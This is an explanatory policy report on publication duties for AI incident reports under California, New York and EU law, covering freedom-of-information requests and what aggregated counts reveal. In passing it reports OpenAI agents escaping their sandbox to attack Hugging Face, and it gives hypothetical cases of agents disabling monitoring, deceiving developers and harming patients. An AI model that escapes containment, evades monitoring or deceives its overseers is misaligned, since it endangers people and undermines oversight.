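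The one-page summary may also cause confusion. Under section 9795, members receive the full report only if they ask for it, so many will see only the summary, and journalists may quote whichever document they find first. If the full report counted 12 incidents and the summary gave "about a dozen", a forecaster predicting whether the total would exceed 12 would need to know which document decided the question. The full report is the better choice because the statute requires it to contain the incident information, while the summary only has to describe the report's contents.

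### The register of agency reports

Besides the Cal OES website, readers can check a public online list to see whether the office has filed. A separate law, section 10242.5 of the Government Code, requires the Legislative Counsel to keep this list of the reports that agencies owe to the Governor or the Legislature. According to FindLaw's *California Code, Government Code*, the list must include the agency, the subject, the due date and the date on which the Legislative Counsel received the report. An agency that has posted its report online must also supply a link, which the Legislative Counsel must add to the list's website.

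The register already has an entry for the Cal OES report. The Legislative Data Center's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists a due date of 1 January for every year from 2027 to 2038, each with space for a filing date, a title and a link. In August 2026 all of those spaces were blank, as expected five months before the first report was due.

The register treats 1 January 2027 as a deadline, but the statute is less clear because it requires Cal OES to produce reports "beginning" on that date. Elsewhere, SB 53 requires another department to act "on or before" the same date, which is the usual wording for a deadline. Cal OES could therefore argue that a report filed in March 2027 was on time, because its duty only began in January. The register's reading seems more sensible for an annual report, but a question about whether Cal OES will file "on time" should specify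 a date.

A completed entry would be strong evidence that Cal OES had filed. A blank one would be much weaker evidence that it hadn't, because the Legislative Counsel depends on agencies to send their reports and links, and the statute requires only an annual update of the list. The California Assembly's *Record of State and Local Agency Reports Received* (2023), an appendix to the Assembly's journal, covers the reports that arrived under section 9795 in December 2023. If the Assembly still compiles these monthly records, a report that Cal OES filed in January 2027 should appear in that month's record even if the register is out of date.

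The register's descriptions are also less reliable than the statute. The entry for the Cal OES report lists the Legislature as the only recipient, although the law also includes the Governor. The entry for a report from the Attorney General omits a few words, so the Attorney General appears to review employees rather than reports from them. Question writers can use the register for filing dates and links, but the Act is the better source for definitions.

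### Whistleblower reports and the definitions of a developer

From 1 January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce an annual report with anonymized and aggregated information about the employee whistleblower reports that the office has reviewed. The clause, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, nearly matches the one for Cal OES. The report goes to the Governor and, under section 9795, to the Legislature, so the Attorney General must post it online. The Attorney General has one more reason than Cal OES to leave information out, which is the confidentiality of the employee who made the report. The Legislative Data Center's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the same due dates for both reports.

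Unlike Cal OES's summary, this one covers reports from "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The law protects them when they have reasonable cause to believe either that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the Act. The Attorney General could therefore count a report that a company had failed to publish its safety framework, even if nothing had gone wrong with a model. If five employees reported the same problem, it might also appear as five reports.

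Many warnings would never reach the Attorney General, because the Act also protects employees who go to a federal authority or to certain people inside the company, and large frontier developers must run an anonymous internal channel. A fall in the Attorney General's figure could mean that employees had fewer concerns or that they trusted their employers' channels more. The November recommendations would extend whistleblower protection to contractors and former employees, according to CalMatters. If legislators adopted them, the figure could rise because more people qualified for protection.

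The two summaries would still be useful to compare. If the Attorney General reviewed six employee reports in a year when Cal OES reviewed no incidents, some employees might be seeing problems that their companies didn't consider reportable, or all six reports might be about paperwork. The Attorney General's summary could distinguish these explanations only if it sorted reports by subject, which the Act doesn't require. Adding the two figures could count the same event twice, because an employee and a developer could both report it.

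The Attorney General may also be in court over some of these events. In the week that Newsom released his recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. Public filings in that case could reveal more about the attacks than either annual summary, neither of which may identify the company.

A third report is also due by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. In it, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". Section 9795 applies to this report too. The report contains no incident data, but forecasters could use it to anticipate a change in the figures. If the department recommended a lower computing threshold and legislators adopted it, more companies would have to report, and the number of reported incidents could rise for that reason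 alone. The department must also aim for definitions that people outside a company can verify, which would help forecasters estimate how many companies the law covers. It has no duty to review the definition of "critical safety incident", which affects the count most directly.

### New York's fuller report

New York's DFS office must produce its first annual report from 1 January 2028, a year after the RAISE Act takes effect. IRMI's restatement of the Act lists four things that the report must contain:

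- anonymized and aggregated information about the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed since the preceding report
- any information that the office considers relevant to the safety of frontier models
- recommended updates to the Act, if there are any
- any developments relevant to the Act's purposes

The first item is the same as California's and leaves the same doubts about whether a count will appear. The second could make New York's report much more informative. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), an analysis from a government affairs firm, large frontier developers must file disclosure statements with the state and renew them every two years. The DFS office will therefore know how many large developers the law covers, and it could publish that number with the incidents. Four incidents among five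 developers would suggest a much more common problem than four among fifty. But the office decides what is relevant, so a question about the number of developers could go unanswered.

The third item could support a question that doesn't depend on a count, such as "Will the DFS office's first report recommend a change to the definition of a critical safety incident?" The answer would be clear to anyone who can read the report. California has no direct equivalent, because Cal OES isn't required to make recommendations and the Department of Technology reviews only the three definitions of models and developers.

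New York's grounds for withholding information match California's, but its list of recipients is more specific. The report goes to nine office-holders: the governor, the leaders of both parties in each house of the legislature, and the chair and ranking member of two committees, one in the Senate that deals with internet and technology and one in the Assembly that deals with science and technology. As IRMI restates it, the Act doesn't require the DFS office to post the report online, and doesn't refer to a general law like section 9795. Unless another New York law requires posting, the office could comply by sending the report only to those nine people.

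The report is unlikely to stay secret. Leaders of both parties would have it, and nothing in the restated text forbids them to release it. The requirement to anonymize the report and remove trade secrets also makes most sense if the Legislature expected the public to read it, since officials can already receive the underlying incident reports. Still, a forecaster might have to rely on a copy on a senator's website or a few figures in a press release. A question that required the DFS office to publish the number could then fail to resolve correctly even though the number was public.

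The Act exempts "any report transmitted from the office to another governmental entity" from the state's freedom of information law. The exemption follows a passage about passing incident reports and risk summaries to other agencies, so it probably applies only to those documents. Read literally, though, it could include the annual report, which the office must transmit to the governor and legislators, and make that report harder to obtain. The DFS office could remove the doubt by posting the report.

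MultiState notes that the office may also consider "additional reporting or publication requirements" beyond those in the Act when it writes regulations. For example, it might require developers to publish a short account of each incident once the danger had passed. Forecasters could then check the annual report against these accounts.

New York has no counterpart to California's whistleblower summary. Lawmakers removed whistleblower protections from the RAISE Act before passing it. MultiState reports that the office of the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, believed New York's existing labor law already covered most of the conduct in question.

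### Illinois

Illinois's frontier AI law also covers incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's report for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Ziosi and colleagues count it among the frameworks that California's SB 53 inspired. That resemblance is a poor guide to what Illinois must publish, because New York copied most of California's incident clause and the two states still differ on whether the authority must post its report. Anyone writing a question about Illinois should check in Senate Bill 315 whether an agency must produce an annual summary, who receives it, when the first one is due and whether any law requires it to be posted online.

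### The EU's position on totals

Article 55 doesn't require the AI Office to publish a total or summary of the serious incidents that providers report to it. The information providers submit falls under Article 78, which requires the Commission and national authorities to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain. Article 78 protects trade secrets and public and national security interests, among other things.

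As in California, other parts of the law do require publication. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of general-purpose models with systemic risk and keep it up to date. Article 112, in the version adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to produce a public report on the whole Act by 2 August 2029 and every four years after that. The Commission could include incident totals in that report, but Article 112 doesn't require it to.

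The Commission could still commit to publishing totals outside these articles, in guidelines or in the AI Office's work programme, and amendments to the Act came into force in July 2026. Before writing a question about European totals, an author should therefore look for a current commitment and name the publication that contains it. A question that asks only how many serious incidents the AI Office "will report" assumes a publication that Article 55 doesn't require.

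The AI Office could probably publish totals. Article 78 protects the contents of the reports, but a number that combined reports from several companies would reveal little about any of them. The Commission's reporting form should also make the reports easier to tabulate. A European total might cover more than general-purpose models. Under Article 73, national authorities must notify the Commission of serious incidents involving high-risk systems, so once those duties apply, the Commission will hold both kinds of report and could publish a combined total.

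According to GovAI, OpenAI notified EU authorities of the attack on Hugging Face. If OpenAI sent that notice to the AI Office, a count of the notifications the office received in 2026 should be at least one. A count of serious incidents could still be zero if the office decided that the attack didn't meet the definition.

### The publication duties compared

| Duty | Required content | Recipients | Grounds for withholding | First due | Must it go online? |
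|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cal OES incident summary | Anonymized and aggregated information on reviewed critical safety incidents | Legislature and Governor | Trade secrets or cybersecurity of a developer, public safety, national security, other legal bans | 1 January 2027 | Yes, under section 9795 |
| California Attorney General's whistleblower summary | Anonymized and aggregated information on reviewed employee reports | Legislature and Governor | Same as Cal OES, plus employee confidentiality | 1 January 2027 | Yes, under section 9795 |
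| California Department of Technology's report on definitions | Recommendations on three definitions of models and developers | Legislature | None in the clause | 1 January 2027 | Yes, under section 9795 |
| New York DFS office's annual report | Anonymized and aggregated information on reviewed critical safety incidents, other safety information, recommended changes to the Act, relevant developments | Governor and eight legislative leaders and committee members | Same as Cal OES | 1 January 2028 | The Act doesn't require it |
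| EU AI Office, incidents under Article 55 | No summary required by Article 55 | None named | Confidentiality under Article 78 | None set | Article 55 doesn't require it |

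## Requests under freedom-of-information laws

Freedom-of-information laws let people ask a public authority for documents it holds, and the authority must release them unless an exemption applies. Authorities will almost certainly refuse requests for AI incident reports, because California and New York exempt the reports by statute and the European Commission has strong grounds for withholding them. Requests have a better chance if they ask for the number of reports, the dates they arrived or an agency's emails about whether an event was reportable, because no exemption clearly covers those records. No court seems to have ruled on such a request, so its prospects depend on how courts have treated other records, such as police employment data and cartel files.

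### California's three exempt reports

The California Public Records Act applies to state and local agencies, including Cal OES. An agency has 10 days to tell a requester whether it holds records it can release and to give its reasons, according to *AB 370* (2025), an update for public agencies by the law firm LCW. The agency can take up to 14 more days in unusual circumstances, such as a cyberattack that locks it out of its files.

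SB 53 exempts three kinds of report from that Act, according to the text that Counsel Stack reproduces:

- critical safety incident reports that Cal OES receives
- large developers' reports on the catastrophic risks of using their own models internally
- whistleblower reports from covered employees

The exemption applies whether or not release would do any harm, and it never expires, so a report on a flaw fixed in 2026 would still be exempt in 2036. Cal OES probably doesn't have to release a redacted version either, because the whole report is exempt. CalMatters (2025) noted that even lawmakers' copies may be redacted.

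An exemption lets an agency withhold a document but doesn't forbid releasing it. Cal OES could therefore publish an incident report unless another law, such as trade-secret law, prevented it. It is unlikely to do so, since it invites people to submit reports "confidentially". The exemption also doesn't stop whoever wrote a report from publishing it. If Hugging Face had reported the attack on its systems, it could have put its own report online the same day.

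The wording leaves two gaps. The first is that SB 53's exemption doesn't mention reports of imminent danger that a developer makes to the police or another authority instead of Cal OES, as it may do. A copy held by the police would still be hard to get, because the Public Records Act separately exempts police investigations. A county health department that received a warning about a pathogen would probably have to rely on the Act's general exemption, which applies when the public interest in secrecy clearly outweighs the public interest in disclosure. Its case for secrecy would be good while the danger lasted but weaker a year later.

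The other gap concerns reports of events that turn out not to qualify. The exemption covers a report "of a critical safety incident". California officials decided that the Hugging Face attack wasn't one, so a requester could argue that any report about it isn't exempt. The state constitution supports this argument by requiring courts to read limits on public access narrowly. But under that reading, a report of a borderline event would lose its confidentiality as soon as the office decided the event fell below the threshold. Developers would then have a reason to report only clear cases, and a court might reject the reading to avoid that.

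Requests filed by AI agents may face a separate problem in California. In August 2026 the Legislature passed Senate Bill 1159, under which agencies need not treat messages from bots like messages from people. State Senator Christopher Cabaldon, who wrote the bill, said that "AI is not entitled to 10 days", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). If the bill has become law, having a person send the request would avoid this problem.

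### New York's exemption

New York's Freedom of Information Law gives an agency five business days to grant a request, refuse it or say when it will answer. According to IRMI, the RAISE Act exempts incident reports, summaries of internal-use risk and any report that the DFS office sends to another governmental entity from that law.

The third exemption makes New York's protection easier to apply than California's when one agency shares a report with another. If the DFS office passed a report to the state police, the police could refuse a request for it without showing that an investigation was under way. Any copies of federal reports that developers send the office are probably also exempt, because the developers submit them under the Act.

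### The European Union's presumption of secrecy

The AI Office is part of the European Commission, so Regulation 1049/2001 on access to documents applies to the reports it holds. The regulation gives a right of access to EU citizens and to people and companies based in the EU. The Commission may answer other people but doesn't have to, so an American forecaster might need a European colleague to file the request. The Commission has 15 working days to reply and can extend that once. After a refusal, the applicant can ask the Commission to reconsider, and then complain to the European Ombudsman or sue in the EU's General Court.

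The Commission must refuse access if release would undermine public security, whatever the public interest in disclosure. It must also refuse if release would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure". An incident report could fall under all three exceptions.

The Commission normally has to examine each requested document and release the harmless parts, but the Court of Justice has relaxed this duty for some kinds of file. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), an energy company wanted documents from a cartel investigation to support a claim for damages. The Court held that the Commission could presume, without checking each document, that releasing the file would harm both the companies involved and its own investigations. An applicant must then show that the presumption doesn't apply to a particular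 document or that an overriding public interest justifies its release. General appeals to transparency are rarely enough.

It is unclear whether this presumption extends to AI incident reports. The main argument for extending it is that Article 55 of the AI Act puts incident information under the confidentiality rules in Article 78, much as competition law restricts the use of cartel files. The main argument against is that the Court has accepted the presumption only for certain kinds of file, mostly from formal proceedings, and many incident reports will never lead to formal proceedings. If the presumption didn't apply, an applicant might get a heavily redacted report.

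The Commission could also choose not to rely on the presumption of confidentiality. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), a drug company tried to stop the EU's medicines regulator from releasing a redacted report on a clinical trial. The company lost, and the Court held that an institution may use such a presumption but does not have to. The AI Office could therefore examine incident reports one by one, although Article 78 would still require it to protect trade secrets and security.

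Each country's access law governs requests for the Article 73 reports that its national authorities hold, so the same document might be easier to get in one country than in another.

### The number of reports and their dates

Suppose a forecaster asks Cal OES in February 2027 for any record that shows how many incident reports it received in 2026. To succeed, the request has to meet three conditions:

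1. **Cal OES holds a record of the number or can extract one.** California agencies don't have to create new records. In *Haynie v. Superior Court* (2001), the state's Supreme Court held that an agency needn't prepare an inventory of the documents it is withholding. In *Sander v. Superior Court* (2018), an appeal court held that the State Bar didn't have to recode its data on exam candidates to make them anonymous. Agencies do have to extract data they already hold, and they can charge for the programming. An online portal probably stores the date of each submission, which would make a count simple.
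2. **SB 53's exemption doesn't cover the record.** The exemption covers reports that other people submit to Cal OES, and a log that its staff keep isn't one. In *Commission on Peace Officer Standards and Training v. Superior Court* (2007), a newspaper wanted police officers' names, departments and dates of employment. The state's Supreme Court ruled that these facts weren't confidential merely because they also appeared in confidential personnel files. A court could reason in the same way about the number of reports.
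3. **No other exemption applies.** The Public Records Act also exempts records of complaints to certain agencies and of their investigations, and Cal OES is one of those agencies. The office could argue that a log of incident reports is a record of this kind. It could also use the general exemption, although it would struggle to explain how a bare number harms the public.

Cal OES might argue that the Legislature intended the annual summary to be the only source of aggregated information. SB 53 doesn't say so, and the state constitution requires limits on public access to be read narrowly, which favours the requester. A requester therefore seems able to get the total number of reports, though perhaps only by suing. A list of the dates on which Cal OES received them would be harder to get, because readers could guess who had filed a report that arrived, say, 12 days after a widely reported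 outage at one company.

A reply that releases no records can also be informative. If Cal OES said it had no incident reports, the answer to the forecaster's question would be zero. If it said the reports were exempt under SB 53, it would imply that at least one existed. The agency could avoid this implication by refusing to release "any such records, if they exist".

New York's law is more favourable to requests for counts. Agencies can withhold many internal documents but not the "statistical or factual tabulations or data" in them, which fairly describes a table of incident reports. They needn't create new records, but they must retrieve data from a computer system if they can do so with reasonable effort, as the state's highest court confirmed in *Data Tree v. Romaine* (2007). Writing a program to retrieve the data doesn't count as creating a record. The DFS office could still object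 that a particular date would reveal a company's confidential business information.

The Commission doesn't have to create new documents to answer a request. Under the Court of Justice's ruling in *Typke v Commission* (2017), a list of all incident notifications counts as an existing document if an AI Office employee can produce it with a routine search using the database's existing tools, but not if someone would have to write a new search. In *CDC Hydrogene Peroxide v Commission* (2011), the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal to release the table of contents of a cartel file. That ruling helps requesters because a list of documents reveals much less than the documents themselves, but it came before the *EnBW* judgment strengthened the Commission's position.

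### Emails about whether an event was reportable

Cal OES has had to decide whether the Hugging Face attack was reportable. A spokesperson said that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", according to Mission Local. The office has probably put some of its reasoning in writing, and those documents could be more useful to forecasters than a count because they would show how California applies its definition in borderline cases.

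SB 53's exemption doesn't mention correspondence. An email from a developer asking whether it must report an event isn't a report, at least in the ordinary sense. If the email attached a draft report or described the incident in as much detail as a report would, Cal OES could reasonably withhold that part. The rest might still fall under the exemption for the office's investigations, the protection for trade secrets or the privilege for legal advice. Because of that privilege, a request would almost certainly not obtain advice from the office's own lawyers on the meaning of "loss of control". It would be much more likely to obtain a short email telling a company that its incident wasn't reportable.

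In New York, the exemption for internal documents wouldn't cover letters between the DFS office and a developer, because a company isn't an agency. The office would have to rely on other grounds, such as trade secrets or an active investigation. In the EU, the Commission could argue that its letters with a provider belong to the same file as the incident report, so any presumption that protected the report would also protect the letters.

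Some authorities publish their correspondence without a request. In August 2026 the Attorneys General of Iowa and 14 other states (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the attack on Hugging Face, and the letter is online. SB 53's exemption doesn't apply to records held by those states, which would include any written reply from OpenAI. A forecaster who can't get a developer's letters from California might try Iowa or Texas under those states' access laws.

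### Copies held by other bodies

If Cal OES passes an incident report to another body, the recipient determines which access law applies:

- **Another California agency.** The Public Records Act still applies, and so does the exemption, because the document is still a report submitted to Cal OES.
- **The Legislature.** The Public Records Act doesn't cover the Legislature, which has an open-records law of its own. SB 53 doesn't mention that law, but it has its own exemptions, including one for correspondence with individual members. A requester would have to argue that a report sent to a committee isn't correspondence of that kind.
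- **A federal agency.** The federal Freedom of Information Act applies, and a state's secrecy rule isn't a ground for refusal under it. The agency would probably use the exemption for confidential business information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that this covers information that a company keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy.

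According to a bill before the California Legislature, a 2015 federal law exempts technical details of cyber threats from a state's access law when companies or federal agencies share them with the state. Congress passed that law for a limited period, so a requester should check whether it is still in force. If it is, Cal OES could use it to withhold the technical parts of its correspondence about an AI cyberattack, even where SB 53 does not exempt them.

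Court cases may be the easiest way for outsiders to see documents. At the end of September 2026, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in an inquiry into its models and cybersecurity, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. Journalists and forecasters cannot issue subpoenas, and the Public Records Act exempts the Attorney General's investigation files. But Bonta has since sued, and court filings in California are public unless a judge seals them.

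California's lawsuit alleges that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Bonta also said that the company had failed to provide detailed information on dozens of other incidents. That information could become public if he obtains it and files it with the court.

| Record | California | New York | European Union |
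|---|---|---|---|
| Incident report | Exempt | Exempt | Refusal very likely, but no ruling |
| Existing count of reports | Arguable, fairly strong case for release | Strong case for release | Arguable, fairly strong case for release |
| List of dates | Arguable, weaker than for a count | Good case unless a date identifies a company | Arguable, weaker than for a count |
| Emails with a developer about the threshold | Partial release possible | Partial release possible | Refusal likely |
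| Count that would need a new record | No duty to create one, but must extract existing data | No duty to create one, but must make reasonable efforts to retrieve data | No duty to create one, but must run routine searches |

### Requests made so far

No request for SB 53 incident reports, successful or not, appears to be public, though some may exist because requesters needn't publish them. There were no New York reports to request in 2026 because the state's reporting duty hadn't begun. It is unclear whether anyone has asked the Commission for Article 55 reports.

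People can file requests through MuckRock, a website that publishes the request and the agency's answer. Cal OES's Office of Legal Affairs answered an unrelated request that Neef (2024) filed there. A request about SB 53 would put the office's interpretation of the exemption on record, even if the office refused to release anything. Requesting a count, a log of dates and the emails about the Hugging Face attack separately would take little effort and would keep an exemption for one from delaying the others.

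### The case for secrecy

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any law that limits public access to official documents. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) justifies keeping AI incident reports confidential on the ground that they may contain information that "could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident". For example, in the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a service that fetches software packages, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. A public report filed before OpenAI had fixed the flaw would have shown attackers where to look.

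Another argument is that confidentiality makes developers more candid. Developers have to judge for themselves whether a model's deception is serious enough to report, and if reports were made public, their lawyers would have a strong reason to conclude that it isn't. This argument is weaker than it first appears, because the exemption keeps reports from journalists and competitors but still lets Cal OES pass them to other state agencies, including the Attorney General's office, which can sue the company. Candour matters most where the law leaves developers a choice, such as whether to amend an early report or to report an incident with a smaller model.

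Protecting trade secrets is the third common reason for such a broad exemption, and the least convincing. The Public Records Act already lets agencies protect trade secrets, and Cal OES could remove them before releasing a report. When large developers redact trade secrets from their published safety frameworks, they must keep the redacted information for five years. The public can't request it from the state because the developer holds it.

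SB 1047, the California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have exempted developers' safety protocols and auditors' reports from the Public Records Act, according to the California Legislature's summary. SB 53 instead requires large developers to publish their frameworks, so the state has become more open about developers' plans, though it keeps incident reports confidential.

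### The case against secrecy

The most direct objection is that a report to the state doesn't inform the people at risk. KQED compares SB 53 with California's data breach law, which requires hacked companies to disclose the breach. No similar duty covers AI models that escape their developers' control, so the public depends on companies to volunteer the information. When KQED reported on the attack in July, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such escapes. Other developers hadn't, and outsiders couldn't tell whether they had any to disclose.

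Voluntary disclosure also lets the company decide what outsiders examine. OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate the Hugging Face attack but limited them to an 18-day period, although it had detected irregular activity weeks earlier, according to Mission Local. The researchers also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem. Members of Congress who demanded key records from the company had little success.

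Secrecy also makes it harder to check the regulator. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". If she can't tell, a forecaster can't either. Official figures that outsiders can't check are sometimes wrong. *California admits using high-risk AI* (Johnson, 2026) describes how the state reported in 2025 that its agencies used no high-risk automated decision systems. A year later, officials said the agencies used six, including some that they should have reported the first time.

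*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), the expert report that Newsom commissioned before SB 53, also favours openness. It recommends "public-facing information sharing" alongside protection for whistleblowers and outside evaluation. It also recommends a system for reporting harmful events, partly so that regulators can see where their existing powers fall short. Regulators can learn this from confidential reports, but public trust depends on some of the information getting out.

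The case for secrecy is stronger for the details of a recent incident than for a count of incidents. It also weakens with time, because a developer can fix a software flaw in days or months, but SB 53's exemption is permanent. A law that released redacted reports after, say, two years would keep most of the benefits of confidentiality and let outsiders check the earlier summaries.

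## What anonymized and aggregated figures reveal

Outsiders will have to rely on the states' summaries, which must contain "anonymized and aggregated information". Anonymizing a report removes whatever identifies the people and companies in it but leaves an account of one event. Aggregating reports merges them, usually into counts, so a reader learns how many events there were but little about any of them.

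An authority can anonymize incident reports without aggregating them, and vice versa. "In June an AI agent at a large developer disabled its monitoring tool for nine hours" is anonymized but not aggregated. A statement that a named developer reported four incidents last year is aggregated but not anonymized. Forecasters who want a number need aggregation. If an authority published only anonymized stories, forecasters would have to count them and guess how many the authority had left out.

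Anonymizing also takes more than deleting names. If only one developer supplies agents to hospitals, the phrase "a developer whose agents work in hospitals" identifies that developer. Aggregation hides such details, but it protects companies well only when each count covers many cases.

### Three incidents among six developers

CalMatters predicted in 2025 that the public wouldn't learn from California's summary which AI models posed a threat. Whether that holds depends on how finely Cal OES divides its figures. Suppose the law covers only six developers, A to F, and the office reviews three incidents in a year. The most detailed table it could reasonably publish might look like this:

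| Category | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep | Oct–Dec | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Loss of control | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Stolen or altered weights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

Cal OES could publish just the total, three incidents. If a reader treats each incident as equally likely to come from any of the six developers, the chance that a particular developer had at least one is 1 − (5/6)³, or about 42%. The chance that all three came from the same developer is 1 in 36. No developer stands out, so outsiders can't identify anyone. The developers learn slightly more. If Developer A reported one of the three incidents, it knows that its five competitors reported the other two.

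If Cal OES also published the yearly figure for each category, readers would see a single loss-of-control incident. Loss of control counts only if somebody dies or gets hurt, so journalists or lawyers have probably heard of the event. Suppose newspapers reported in May that Developer B's agent had silenced a hospital alarm and that a patient had died. Readers would conclude that the single case was B's. They would also learn that Cal OES treated the death as a loss of control, which the patient's family could use in court if B had been calling it an ordinary malfunction. Readers probably couldn't identify the two deception cases, because deception needn't harm anyone and may leave no public trace.

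Zeros can be informative too. If thieves had injured a guard while stealing Developer C's model weights, the zero for stolen weights would show that the office hadn't counted the theft, perhaps because C never reported it.

The full table gives every incident its own cell, so readers can compare each one with dated events such as product launches and outages. If D was the only developer to withdraw a model between July and September, readers would suspect that D was behind that quarter's deception incident. They could easily be wrong, because D might have withdrawn the model to save money, or Cal OES might sort incidents by the date of its review. A detailed table can therefore harm a company that reported nothing, since nobody outside Cal OES could check the company's denial.

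Readers could most easily match cases to the companies that disclose the most. CalMatters noted that only three of 13 companies studied by a Stanford University transparency group regularly reported incidents. A summary that exposed those three more than the others would give them a reason to disclose less.

### Hidden cells, ranges and prose

Statistical agencies often suppress small counts by replacing any count below a minimum, such as five, with a symbol. Hiding one cell is rarely enough. If Cal OES hid only the yearly figure for loss of control, a reader could subtract the other categories from the total (3 − 2 − 0 − 0) to get 1, so the office would also have to hide a second cell or the total. With a minimum of five, it would hide every number in the table except the zeros.

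A reader can also subtract one publication's count from another's. If California counted three incidents and New York counted two over the same months, the third might involve a model that New York's law doesn't cover, and only one developer may have such a model. This inference would be weaker than a subtraction within one table, because different review cutoffs could produce the same gap.

A range such as "fewer than five incidents" protects the companies and still lets a forecaster rule out ten. But it isn't precise enough to determine whether there were more than two. It would also hide a rise from one incident to four, while a rise from four to five would move the figure into the next range and look like a bigger change than it was.

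The third option is a prose description, such as "a small number of incidents, mostly involving deception", which is the easiest to write but the hardest to score a forecast against. SB 53 sets no minimum count and leaves the method to Cal OES. An exact total with a few sentences about the kinds of incident would be a sensible compromise.

### What a total counts

Even an exact total is hard to interpret if readers don't know what it counts. Suppose Developer E's agent escapes its controls in November 2027 and tampers with software at three clinics, injuring a patient at one. E files a report with Cal OES that month and an amended report in December. Each clinic also files a report. By the end of the year, the office has reviewed E's original report and one clinic's report.

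| Unit | Total |
|---|---|
| Events, treating the escape and its consequences as one | 1 |
| Events, treating each clinic separately | 3 |
| Original reports from developers | 1 |
| Developer reports, including amended ones | 2 |
| Reports from the public | 3 |
| All reports received | 5 |
| Reports reviewed | 2 |
| Incidents reviewed | 1 |

The state summaries cover reviewed incidents, so they should count an event that prompted five reports once at most, and not at all if the office hadn't finished its review by the cutoff. But a journalist who heard that the office had received five reports might write that there had been five incidents.

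Under a federal crash-reporting scheme, the number of reports could differ from the number of crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, orders companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving. According to *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*, by the law firm Sidley, an earlier version of the order made every company file a monthly report, so a company with no crashes would file 12 a year. Two companies might also have to report the same crash if one had built the car and the other its automated driving equipment. The third amended version of the order dropped the monthly reports and the general requirement to report a crash twice. The number of reports would have fallen as a result, even if the number of crashes stayed the same.

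### ENISA's count of telecom incidents

The closest existing match to California's summary comes from the EU, where telecom operators report significant security incidents to national authorities, which send summaries to the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA). Most of these incidents are outages, and operators report them whether the cause was an attack, a storm or a mistake. Each year ENISA publishes what *Telecom Security Incidents 2024* (Naydenov, Rodrigues Carvalho and Taurins, 2025) calls "anonymised and aggregated information", the same phrase as in SB 53 apart from the spelling. ENISA's version contains many figures, so the phrase evidently allows them, which is a modest reason to hope that Cal OES will publish a count.

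The 2024 edition counts 188 incidents, up from 156 in 2023. The total is the same throughout, and the main causes add up to it: 113 system failures, 35 human errors, 25 natural phenomena and 15 malicious actions. The smaller figures are less reliable. The incidents sorted by type add up to 187. The summary lists 52 third-party failures in 2023, but a later chapter lists 38. The rise to 65 in 2024 was therefore either 25% or about 70%, and a forecasting question about third-party failures in 2023 would have two official answers.

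The rise of 32 incidents doesn't show that networks got worse. Naydenov and colleagues warn that most countries have lowered their reporting thresholds in recent years, which brings in smaller incidents. The number of user hours lost (the users affected by each incident multiplied by its length in hours) fell from 3,906 million to 1,743 million. They take this as a sign that networks are becoming more resilient. The evidence for that is fairly weak, because nearly all of the fall came from faulty software changes. These caused 2,731 million lost user hours in 2023 and a little over 500 million in 2024, so one bad year for software updates could reverse the trend.

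ENISA seems willing to publish very small counts. It reports that arson caused one incident in 2023, with about 2 million user hours lost. ENISA's public data tool hides the country and the operator, but an outage that large probably made the local news, so a determined reader could identify the operator. That may do little harm, because the operator's customers already knew about the outage. A developer that caught its own model deceiving it would have much more to lose from being identified, so Cal OES has more reason to hide a single case.

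Incident totals depend heavily on the reporting threshold. Romania's telecom regulator counted 861 incidents in 2024, up from 497 in 2023, according to Mobile Europe's *Romania's telcos are fixing faults faster*. That is more than four times ENISA's total for all 28 countries that sent reports, because ENISA receives reports of only the most significant incidents. The count grew 73% in Romania and about 20% in ENISA's figures, so a forecaster who used one series to predict the other would have been badly wrong about 2024.

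A question can also be ambiguous when one agency keeps two counts. *2024 Telecommunications Cyber Threat Overview* (Boutemeur, 2025), a March 2025 presentation by ENISA's head of threat analysis, gives a figure of 30 cybersecurity incidents in the telecom sector in 2024, collected from public sources. Boutemeur's notes also mention the 188 reported incidents. "How many telecom cyber incidents did ENISA record in 2024?" could therefore resolve to 30, to 188, or to 15 if only malicious actions qualify.

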